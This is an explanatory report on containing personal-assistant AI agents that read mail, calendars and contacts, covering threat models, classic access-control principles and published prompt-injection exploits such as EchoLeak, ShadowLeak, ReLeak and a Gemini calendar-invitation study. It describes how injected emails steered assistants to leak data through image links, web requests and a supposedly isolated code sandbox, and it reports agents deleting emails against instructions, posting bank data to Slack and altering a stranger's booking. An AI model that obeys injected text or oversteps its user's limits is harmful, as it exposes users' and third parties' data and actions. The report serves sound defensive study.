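# Sandboxing AI agents that can read email, calendars and personal databases: threats and containment options

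## What does a personal assistant agent have access to, and what can a sandbox do about it?

A personal assistant agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out tasks in its user's accounts. It searches the user's mail, reads and edits the calendar, looks people up in a contacts database and sends messages in the user's name. A sandbox is a boundary that other software enforces around the agent, limiting what its code and tools can read, write and contact. An assistant gets more useful with every account it can reach, so restricting its access also makes it less useful.

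Several such assistants reached the general public in 2026. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to OpenAI's Japanese announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and arranging travel as typical jobs, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide could use them. Meta's rival, Muse, prompts people to link their email and calendar when they first open the app, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026). *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also describes Amazon's Alexa+, which places orders and makes reservations, and Google's Personal Intelligence, which connects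 the Gemini model to a user's Gmail, Drive and search history. OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own machines, appeared in November 2025 and had more than 360,000 GitHub stars by May 2026, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

### The model, the harness and the tools

Pirch and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model only takes in and produces text. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching mail or creating a calendar event. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, runs its tool calls and applies any rules. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as the setting in which the model works, rather than as a set of extras. Stanley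 and colleagues note that the provider usually hosts the model remotely, while the harness often runs on the user's computer with access to the files there.

Suppose a user's assistant has tools for email, the calendar and a contacts database. The user asks it to write a briefing for tomorrow's meeting and send it to the attendees. One attendee is a stranger, who also sent the invitation.

In the execution cycle that Pirch and colleagues describe, the harness waits for an event, such as a user message or a scheduled trigger, and checks that the sender is allowed to give the agent orders. It then assembles an opening block of text from the assistant's standing instructions, relevant items from its long-term memory, the session history and a description of each available tool. The harness puts this block and the user's request at the start of a message list and passes the whole list to the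 model.

The model answers with a tool call, in this case a calendar search. The harness runs the search and appends the result to the list. That result contains the time, the attendees' names and the description that the stranger typed into the invitation. On the next pass, the model reads the longer list and calls the mail search, which adds text from anyone who has written to the user about the subject. The model then looks up contacts, writes a draft and calls the mail tool to send it. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or after a maximum number of steps.

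By the end, the message list holds the user's request, the stranger's description, old emails and perhaps some private notes about the attendees. This list is the model's context, a single run of text. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-type agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted material into a shared context. The model can therefore treat a sentence in the invitation as an order, which is called prompt injection. Developers usually warn against this in the standing instructions, but only the model acts on those warnings, and later text can override them.

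### Tokens, connectors and local files

An assistant usually gets access to a mailbox through a delegated token. Under OAuth, a common standard for this, the user signs in on the mail provider's own page, then reviews and approves the permissions the assistant requests, called "scopes" (for example, read access to a calendar). The provider then issues a token, a string of characters that lets the assistant use the account within those scopes. A token is a kind of credential, as are passwords and keys.

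OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how ChatGPT handles credentials for connected apps. OpenAI stores an encrypted refresh token, uses it to obtain short-lived access tokens when calls need them, and never receives the user's password. It also keeps the tokens out of the model's context, so text that misleads the model is unlikely to extract them. This protects the credentials much better than it protects the mail, because the platform still uses the tokens for the permitted calls that the model requests.

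A connector is a tool or set of tools that links an agent to an outside account or service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format in which a server lists its functions and an agent calls them. It matters who runs that server. OpenAI runs its app platform on its own private cloud network, but business customers can add their own connectors, whose servers are outside OpenAI's environment. OpenAI advises organisations to treat any data sent to these servers as shared externally.

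Some connectors also copy data in advance. ChatGPT's "sync apps" build a searchable index of files the user already has permission to read, and refresh it every hour. In one version, an administrator signs in once with privileged credentials to index a whole company's documents, and the platform filters what each employee can retrieve. The assistant's reach then depends on how well the company set its file permissions. Access for the agents that companies build inside ChatGPT likewise depends on existing identity, role, app and connector controls, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

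An agent on the user's own machine needs no such platform. OpenClaw and similar agents work directly with local files, shell commands, mail, calendars and web accounts, and the owner has to supply the account credentials and keys. Hosted assistants are gaining broader access too. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's Password Manager. Unlike a token, which can be limited in scope, a password generally lets the agent do anything its owner could do on the site.

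The assistant probably has access to far more than it needs for the meeting briefing. Read access to a mailbox typically covers every message, including those from the bank and the doctor.

### Three places to put a boundary

Zhou and colleagues describe sandboxing as a controlled execution boundary that limits what an agent can read, write and modify. The boundary has to lie outside the model; otherwise the model could ignore it. Separating the boundary from the software that handles incoming text also helps. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the checks on file access ran at the same privilege level as input processing, an arrangement that operating system designers have long avoided.

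In a personal assistant, a sandbox may restrict the code that the agent runs. Assistants often write short programs, for example to turn search results into a table for a briefing. The harness can run these programs in a separate environment that has its own disk and no access to the user's files. This environment may be a lightweight restricted process or a heavier virtual machine, which is a simulated computer.

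A sandbox may also limit network requests. A program or browser inside it can try to contact any server on the internet. Egress control determines which of those requests may leave, commonly through an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused.

The harness, or a gateway in front of the connector, can inspect each connector call before running it. It might allow the agent to read the calendar but not delete events, or to send mail only to certain addresses.

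People who know sandboxes from coding agents tend to think of the code and the network, which is a reasonable place to start for those agents. Zhou and colleagues' two examples, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly work on files. If the files are a copy and the network is closed, a mistake stays largely inside the sandbox.

A sandbox encloses the machine that runs the agent's code, but the user's mailbox is on the servers of Google, Microsoft or another provider. When the assistant sends a message, the provider checks that the request has a valid token and delivers the message. The assistant doesn't have to break out of the sandbox to do this, because the user connected the mailbox so that such requests would work. Stronger isolation around the agent's code therefore doesn't affect these requests.

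Egress control is also of limited help here. The assistant can send mail only if the mail provider is on the allowlist, and the server's address is the same whether the message goes to a colleague or a thief. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) states that each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. OpenAI can isolate that computer, but the apps are outside it, and what the dot can do in them depends on the access token and any rules applied to the call itself.

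Such a rule has to account for what each tool does with its input. Stanley and colleagues note that saving data to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, while emailing the same data reveals it to the mail provider and the recipient. They see personal assistants as having an advantage over coding agents, which improvise shell scripts that are hard to analyse. Assistants mostly call tools with defined functions and arguments, so software can at least read who a message is for before it is sent. For the persistent agents it runs, OpenAI combines sandboxing with trusted control services, automatic review, an identity for the agent and records of what it does, which suggests that the company does not consider code isolation sufficient.

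### Confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer, the harness to the operating system's kernel, and the tools to the requests that programs make of the kernel. The kernel is the core program that controls access to everything else. If the comparison holds, much of the problem of securing an assistant is decades old.

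Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program will not pass the data on. He observed that a leak is harder to notice than bad work, because it generally produces no wrong results or other signs. Total isolation, under which the program may call no other program, would be sufficient, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. He sorted the ways data can leave into storage that others read later, covert channels not intended for communication (such as the load on the machine), and legitimate channels, such as the bill sent to the program's owner. The email to the attendees is a legitimate channel. Blocking it would defeat the task, because the user wants the stranger to have the briefing, but the briefing could include a line from somebody's private mail. Lampson's remedy was "masking",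 in which the caller determines everything that the program puts into such a channel. Here the user would have to write the briefing, or at least check every line, and so do part of the work that the assistant was meant to save. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, a condition that assistants designed to learn their user's preferences cannot meet.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Two others bear directly on agents. Under "fail-safe defaults", the system refuses access unless a rule grants it, as an allowlist does. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object,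 and OpenAI asks for much the same when it tells connector developers to verify scopes on every tool call. Least privilege is harder to apply. The briefing needs one calendar entry, the mail on one subject, a few contact records and one outgoing message. But the user usually grants the token once, before anybody knows what jobs will follow, so it has to be broad enough for all of them and gives each job more access than it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules, and a mailbox-wide token certainly warrants a warning under least privilege.

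The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, which Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. A compiler, the program that turns written code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. A user gave the compiler the billing file's name as the destination for some debugging output, the operating system accepted the compiler's permission as valid, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Every component had followed its rules. Hardy concluded that the compiler held both its own authority and its caller's, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Blocking that one file name would not have solved the problem, since the directory held other sensitive files. He instead proposed capabilities,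 which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use, so that a caller can only pass on a destination it already has the right to write to. The assistant is also a deputy of this kind. It carries the user's authority over the mailbox while reading text from people who have none, and if the stranger's invitation steers it into a call, the mail provider receives a valid token. In one respect the assistant is worse off than the compiler, which received the file name separately from its instructions. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal definition of a program's freedom from such attacks and related it to information flow integrity, which is roughly the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted actions.

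## Whom and what does the sandbox have to guard against?

Outsiders can attack an assistant, for example through a meeting invitation, but assistants have also leaked and destroyed their users' data with no outsider involved. A threat model specifies what a system has to protect, from whom, and which dangers its designers leave to others. Published designs for containing agents differ on all three points, so a guarantee that holds under one threat model may provide very little protection under another.

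### What is at stake

Someone who can read the user's mail can often take over accounts that the assistant has never touched, because many websites reset a forgotten password by emailing a link. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives password-reset messages as its example of what an attacker would go after. Credentials are also an asset, because a thief who has the token can use the account directly, without going through the agent or any rule that the harness applies to it. The calendar shows where the user will be. The contacts database holds details of other people, who probably never agreed to let an assistant read them.

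The assistant also creates private data. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), a paper on assistants that run as part of a device's operating system, lists drafts, summaries, inferred facts, long-term memories and logs as assets alongside the raw messages. The Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026) gives an example from a Google Research report of how such data can leak. An assistant tells a restaurant about its user's dietary restrictions and tells a pharmacy when they take their medication. Neither message mentions a diagnosis, but anyone who sees both could work it out. The researchers also point out that when the user deletes an email, a summary of it remains in the assistant's memory as what they call a "ghost".

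Some assets need protection for reasons other than secrecy. An email from the user's account carries the user's authority, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a message that asks a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. A missing warning or a changed phone number can also do harm without revealing any secrets. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds the audit trail, because nobody can establish afterwards what an agent did if the agent could edit the record.

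Security engineers sort these losses into three kinds. A loss of confidentiality means data reaches someone not entitled to it. A loss of integrity means someone changes records, or acts in the user's name, without permission. A loss of availability means the user can't access the data when they need it. The attacker in *Design Patterns* has one goal of each kind: to exfiltrate data from the mailbox or calendar, to send or alter mail in the user's name, and to delete or hide messages. A Google paper that Willison quotes uses only two categories, "sensitive data disclosure" and "rogue actions".

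Most controls don't protect against both leaks and unwanted changes. A read-only token stops the agent from changing records but doesn't stop it from leaking them. A backup can restore deleted mail but can't recall a leaked message.

### Who or what can do the damage

Anyone who has the user's address can send text that the assistant will read. The attacker in *Design Patterns* can only send emails and calendar invitations, with any text, images and attachments, but that is enough to attack the assistant. The user doesn't have to ask the assistant for anything. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an office assistant that stays inactive until an event triggers it, and an incoming email or invitation is such an event. An outsider can therefore choose when the assistant runs and some of what it reads.

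A malicious tool provider can steal data without deceiving the model. In September 2025, somebody posing as the email delivery company Postmark published a fake email connector called postmark-mcp. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added code that secretly copied emails to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The exposed mail included password-reset links. The model had read nothing suspicious, and the mail went out through a tool the user had chosen. Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their mail logs and consider replacing any credentials sent by email during that time.

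Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes local tools, whose code users can read and whose version they can pin, from remote tools, which can change at any time after users approve them. The fake connector was a local tool, so users could inspect its code, but this helped only those who did.

An honest provider is also a risk if somebody breaks into its systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a hypothetical example. An attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, inherits all the agent's privileges, and can then modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

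Whether to count the user as a threat depends on whose data the assistant can reach. *Design Patterns* does not count the user of an email assistant as a threat, because the assistant has the same access as the user, who would gain nothing by attacking it. That reasoning fails for the six agencies' example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking.

Honest users can be careless or gullible, too. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes employees who connect an assistant to their work email by clicking "Allow", as they would for a mileage tracker, and notes that most Microsoft 365 setups do nothing to stop them. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher's email persuaded an employee to launch Claude Code with a prepared prompt, which told the agent to read cloud credentials and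 send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's intent had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft.

The model itself can also do harm that nobody asked for. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, told OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. By Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the large inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses a context that has grown too long, and the instruction to wait got lost. Yue couldn't stop the agent by phone and had to run to the computer.

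Shane Mac, who runs a software company, gave a personal agent read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to report only to him, in a chat called "My Personal Exec Team". The agent instead posted his balance, savings and largest expenses to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack. Heaton explains that Mac had connected the work Slack to one of his agents and that all of them shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, adds that the agents shared one cloud computer. The read-only permission kept the agent from moving money, but it didn't stop the data from leaving through a connector that Mac had added for a different agent.

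An agent can also harm people other than its user. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user hadn't explicitly approved, and it couldn't reverse the change.

The model's provider is the hardest party to classify. A remotely hosted model receives the whole context, so Stanley and colleagues treat the provider as one more outside service, which should get the user's data only with permission. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* explicitly excludes a provider that sets out to take everything from the threats it covers. That exclusion is hard to avoid for assistants such as dots, because one company runs the model, the harness and the sandbox. A boundary that the company enforces cannot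 protect users from the company itself, so they have to rely on contracts and the law.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security engineering. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the agent. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attacker needs both. The defender lists the sources and sinks and asks whether text from each source could affect what happens at any sink. If it could, the defender has to remove the source or the sink, or put a check between them.

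OpenAI argues that filtering an agent's inputs isn't enough, because the most effective attacks it now sees resemble social engineering, the persuasion fraudsters use on people. A filter therefore has to do something like detect a lie, often without the necessary context. The company compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to the worker, so the employer's computer systems limit how much the worker can refund. An agent in this position will also be wrong from time to time, and the limit restricts the resulting damage.

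The incidents above support a stronger version of this argument than OpenAI's. No outsider influenced Yue's agent or Mac's, so there was no source to filter, but both had a sink that could do harm. Limiting what an agent can delete or where it can post guards against strangers, deceived users and model errors. It doesn't necessarily guard against a malicious tool. The fake Postmark connector copied emails internally, so the harness would have received an ordinary request to send an email.

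Willison calls three capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. OpenAI calls untrusted content a "source" and external communication a "sink", whereas Stanley and colleagues use "source" for the place the private data comes from.

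As soon as a user connects a mailbox, an email assistant can read private messages, receive messages from anyone and send new ones. A calendar is similar, since it holds private appointments, accepts invitations from outsiders and can send invitations. Willison found the same combination in GitHub's connector, which could open private code, read problem reports that anyone can file, and publish changes.

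Taking one part away is difficult. An assistant that can't read mail from strangers will miss most invitations and enquiries from new people. Removing its ability to send mail may not stop data from leaving either, because according to Willison data can also leave through any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click. He adds that vendors have usually fixed such flaws promptly in their own products, but can do little for users who combine tools from different makers.

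Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knew of failed because the model refused. The trifecta is therefore best read as testing whether theft is possible, not how likely it is. It also covers only theft. An attacker who wants to delete a message or send a false one to a colleague in the same company needs a source and a sink, but no private data or channel to the outside.

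### The meeting briefing, step by step

For the briefing on tomorrow's meeting, the sources and sinks are as follows.

| Step | Source | Private data involved | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the calendar | The stranger's description of the meeting | Other appointments | None |
| Search the mail | Text from anyone who has written about the subject | Old messages | None |
| Look up the contacts | Any details copied from other people's messages | Notes about the attendees | None |
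| Use long-term memory | Outside text that an earlier session saved | Preferences and summaries | Saving new entries, which can mislead later sessions |
| Call the model | None | The whole context | Disclosure to the provider, if the user counts it as a threat |
| Send the briefing | None | Whatever the draft contains | Disclosure to a recipient, or a false message in the user's name |
| Edit or delete mail and appointments (not part of the task) | None | None | Altered or missing records |

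The last row lists these actions because the token may well allow them, whether or not the briefing needs them. The sources are all in the upper rows, but the danger is in the lower ones. The calls share a context, so the stranger's description can influence every call after the calendar search.

A list of approved recipients doesn't remove the main risk either, because the stranger would be on it. If a line of private mail ends up in the briefing, it makes no difference to the person who wrote it whether the stranger planted an instruction or the model misjudged what was relevant.

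### What three published designs assume

Anthropic sorts the risks to its own products by cause: user misuse (including carelessness), model misbehaviour and external attackers. The other two designs come from research papers, which state their assumptions more formally. GAAP, by Stanley and colleagues, is an environment for running agents that tracks private data and asks the user before the data goes to anyone new. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) moves the software that enforces the rules into a separate virtual machine, which the hardware protects from the agent's virtual machine.

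| | Anthropic's categories | GAAP (Stanley and colleagues) | Airlock (Abdollahi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may be hostile or faulty | The user, the model, and outsiders acting through tools, files or the network | The model's output, some or all outside services, and the model's provider, which sees everything the model reads | The agent, the operating system it runs on, and possibly the host computer |
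| What the design relies on | Several overlapping defences, with hard limits on the environment first | GAAP's own software, public descriptions of what each tool discloses, and the user's decisions | The hardware and firmware, the separate virtual machine, and the user's policy |
| What it promises | A limit on the damage, with no formal guarantee | No private data goes to a party the user hasn't authorised | File and network operations follow the policy and leave a record, and the agent can't read the credentials |
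| What it leaves out | The provider as a threat | Integrity, data the user types into the prompt, and the timing and order of prompts | Denial of service, wrong outputs, misuse of authorised remote services, and physical attacks |

These adversaries can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. Airlock's adversary can take over the operating system. Abdollahi and colleagues justify this assumption by citing agents that have escaped from containers and virtual machines. GAAP runs in the same environment as the harness, so an attacker with that much control could presumably switch it off. But GAAP's adversary may also own the services the agent connects to, and Airlock has no guarantees against those services once its policy allows the connection.

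For the meeting briefing, the remote services the assistant connects to matter more. Airlock's policy would have to let the assistant reach the mail server. If the assistant then sent the stranger a page of private correspondence, Abdollahi and colleagues would class this as misuse of an authorised remote service, which they exclude. This limit is inherent in the technique. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware isolation for agents, also does not claim that such isolation prevents prompt injection or misuse of data deliberately released from the protected area. GAAP covers this case and would ask the user before the correspondence was sent. Anthropic acknowledges the same gap in its desktop product, Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine confines the damage to one folder only "until the user adds connectors", such as one for a mailbox.

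None of these designs fits the case of Yue's deleted emails well. The agent had valid access and disclosed nothing, so GAAP would not have been triggered. Airlock checks the destination and general type of each web request, and the deletions would probably have looked like routine traffic to a permitted mail server. The case falls under Anthropic's heading of model misbehaviour, but a virtual machine can't protect messages stored on someone else's server. The only measure in Anthropic's post that would have saved the emails is also the simplest, a narrower tool permission that lets the agent read the inbox but not delete from it.

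## How can an email or calendar invitation take control of the agent?

The stranger who sent the meeting invitation can attack without the user's passwords or access to the user's computer. The attack works if the assistant reads the stranger's text and follows the instructions in it.

### Why a model can mistake text for an instruction

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text from everything in its context. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that text retrieved from an email or document shifts those predictions. An assistant relies on this effect to turn the description of tomorrow's meeting into a briefing, but through the same effect, a sentence in that description can change what the assistant does next.

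Databases have a related problem. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command, the database may run part of that input as a command. Programmers can largely prevent this by requiring the input to follow a strict format. Reddy and Gujral argue that nothing similar works reliably for prompts, because ordinary language has no such format.

Email makes the problem worse because legitimate emails are full of instructions, such as "Please send me the figures by Friday", that the user may well want the assistant to follow. An injected instruction is one the user didn't intend the assistant to follow, but the wording alone may not show this. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes a test email that read like a request to the employee who received it, which made it "inherently difficult" for a filter to recognise the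 email as an attack.

Ravia therefore proposes a narrower term, "LLM scope violation", for cases in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. An email from outside a company should not influence what the model does with data from inside it. Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that reaches protected files through a high-privilege one, which is close to Hardy's confused deputy. The term is more practical than "malicious text" because software can record where an email and a file came from, whereas judging whether a sentence is malicious requires guessing someone's intentions.

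Reddy and Gujral credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with an early demonstration of indirect prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its rules. The attack is indirect because the attacker leaves text where the chatbot will read it, rather than talking to the chatbot. According to OpenAI, early attacks could be as simple as adding a direct order to a Wikipedia article, and models that had not seen such attacks in training often followed the order. Newer models follow bare orders less often, so attackers now use cover stories to make their requests seem legitimate. The OWASP Foundation, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language model applications.

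### Anyone with the address can supply the text

Only a company's own employees can query Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, but it retrieves mail from any sender, so restricting who can log in doesn't stop outsiders from reaching it by email. Ravia reports that anyone could have sent the EchoLeak email, and that as far as the researchers knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have stopped it.

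Calendars are slightly better protected than email. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants, assuming an attacker who knew the victim's email address and could send an invitation or a message. Google Calendar lets users choose whether invitations appear automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded by email. The researchers expect most people to keep the default. They also note Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. The option doesn't help against a colleague, a boss or a former friend, and a stranger who has corresponded with the user before may already count as known.

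The message then has to get into the model's context. In Copilot, this happens when an employee asks something that leads the software to retrieve the email. In the Gemini study, the user typically asked about upcoming events. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to open a message, follow a link or approve anything. Nassi and colleagues use "1/2-click" instead, because asking the assistant a question is still an action. Since people check their mail and meetings several times a day, an attacker would rarely have to wait long.

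### What the patched attacks had in common

Researchers have published several such attacks on widely used assistants, each after the vendor had deployed fixes. Ravia's team, Aim Labs, found EchoLeak in Copilot. The security company Radware found ShadowLeak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles reports from the web and users' own mailboxes (The Record, *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). Aim Labs later became Cato AI Labs, and its *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, presents three new zero-click ways to get data out of Copilot. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates of Microsoft's fixes.

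| Case | Entry | Data reached | Exit | Report and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | An email from any sender | Anything in Copilot's context, including mail, files and chat history | An image address that the browser loaded, relayed by a Microsoft service | Aim Labs reported it in January 2025; Microsoft fixed it in May |
| Invitation study (Gemini) | An invitation, email or shared document | Emails, appointments, location and live video | The phone's web browser or the Zoom app | The researchers reported it on 22 February 2025; Google added defences before they published |
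| ShadowLeak (Deep Research) | An email | Names, addresses and other details in the mailbox | A web address that the agent opened from OpenAI's servers | Radware reported it on 18 June 2025; OpenAI fixed it by early August and marked it resolved on 3 September |
| ReLeak, images (Copilot) | An email | Confidential data the user had access to | An image address, relayed by Microsoft's Bing | Cato reported all three ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026; Microsoft fixed this one on 15 November |
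| ReLeak, files (Copilot) | An email | The same | A document that Copilot created and Microsoft's servers later processed | Microsoft fixed it on 11 November |
| ReLeak, code (Copilot) | An email | The same | A direct connection from the sandbox that runs Copilot's code | Microsoft fixed it on 17 September |

Every attack began with text that an outsider could send to the user. The ways the data left varied much more, because they depended on the features each product offered.

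### EchoLeak: a leak without a send button

Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own when Aim Labs tested it, so there was no send tool to restrict. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen information. When Copilot displayed the answer, the browser automatically loaded the image and so sent the information out.

Microsoft had protections at several points along this path. A classifier was supposed to catch injected instructions before they reached the model, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. The email got past the classifier, and the filter missed some kinds of link. The browser rule blocked the attacker's own site, but the approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from other sites on request, and the data got out through that service.

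The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild and customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its type. That is fair if "real-world" refers to the product, which more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024, but there were no known victims.

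### ShadowLeak: the agent makes the request itself

In the Radware demonstration, an employee asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail. One message contained text that the employee couldn't see but the agent could read. The agent looked up the employee's full name and address elsewhere in the mailbox, then sent them to the researchers' server by opening a web address that contained them.

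With EchoLeak, the user's browser requested the image, on a machine the company could monitor. Deep Research made its request from OpenAI's cloud, which Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of Radware said left no network evidence and made such attacks "nearly impossible to detect" for a business customer. They used Gmail because it is one of the most popular connectors, but said the technique would also apply to others, such as Google Drive, Dropbox and SharePoint. An attacker could steal contracts, meeting notes and customer records in the same way.

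OpenAI's March 2026 post reproduces part of what appears to be the same email. The post doesn't mention ShadowLeak, but it attributes the email to outside researchers in 2025, and details such as a supposed staff restructuring and a request for an employee's name and address match. OpenAI says the attack worked 50% of the time in testing, which is a high rate for an attack that requires only one email. The figure applies to that email combined with one user request, which told the agent to read the day's messages and check every source that might help. A narrower request might have been safer.

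### The invitation study: actions as well as leaks

Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They describe 14 attack scenarios, only some of which involve data theft. In demonstrations, the assistant deleted an appointment, added false ones, opened a smart window, switched on a boiler and streamed video of the user through Zoom. On Android phones it could also open a web page that sent information to the attacker.

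Gemini already had a form of internal isolation. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and starts specialised agents for tasks such as handling the calendar, mail and home devices. Each agent keeps its context private and returns only its output, and only the orchestrator may start other agents. In principle, this prevents a corrupted calendar agent from controlling the windows. But the calendar agent has to report what is in the calendar, including the title of the stranger's invitation, so the injected text reached the orchestrator as ordinary output, and the orchestrator could start the home agent. Splitting an assistant into separate agents gives little protection if each passes outside text to a model with wider powers.

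The researchers adapted a risk assessment method from the car industry. They score an attack from 0 to 3 on six factors and average the scores. Most of their attacks need only a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine question from the user (2). These scores average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards is labelled "very likely". The label is misleading because the score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anybody tries it.

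The method then combines this score with the worst harm the attack could do. Stolen emails count as critical and stolen appointments as severe, while a deleted appointment is minor because the user can restore it, assuming they notice in time. On this basis, the researchers rate 73% of the threats as high to critical. They estimate that countermeasures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

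Google called the techniques "theoretical" in a statement that the researchers printed at its request, although they had sent Google videos of the techniques working. Google still treated the report as urgent. It added more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected text, and says it validated these measures through extensive internal testing. Nassi and colleagues note that similar protections Google had described publicly were either ineffective or not yet in place during the study.

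### ReLeak: the same entry a year later

Like EchoLeak, the ReLeak attacks began with an email that nobody opened but that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that Microsoft had changed its defences since EchoLeak, but Copilot could still treat instructions from untrusted sources as part of its task. Two of the three routes for getting data out relied on abilities Copilot had gained since EchoLeak.

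When data left through a file, Copilot first saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file in the user's cloud storage, and Microsoft's servers processed it in the background. In Cato's tests, the confidential data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not the employee opened the file. A user who closed the chat at the first sign of trouble could still have lost data.

Of the three flaws, the one that let data out through code execution is the most relevant to sandboxing. Copilot can write and run short Python programs in an isolated environment. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that these environments have no incoming or outgoing network traffic, but Cato's researchers got data out of one directly. The flaw's severity score was later raised from 7.4 to 8.6. Microsoft fixed it first, roughly four to seven weeks after Cato's report, while the other two fixes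 took about three months or more. During that time, customers could not repair the flaws themselves or know about them.

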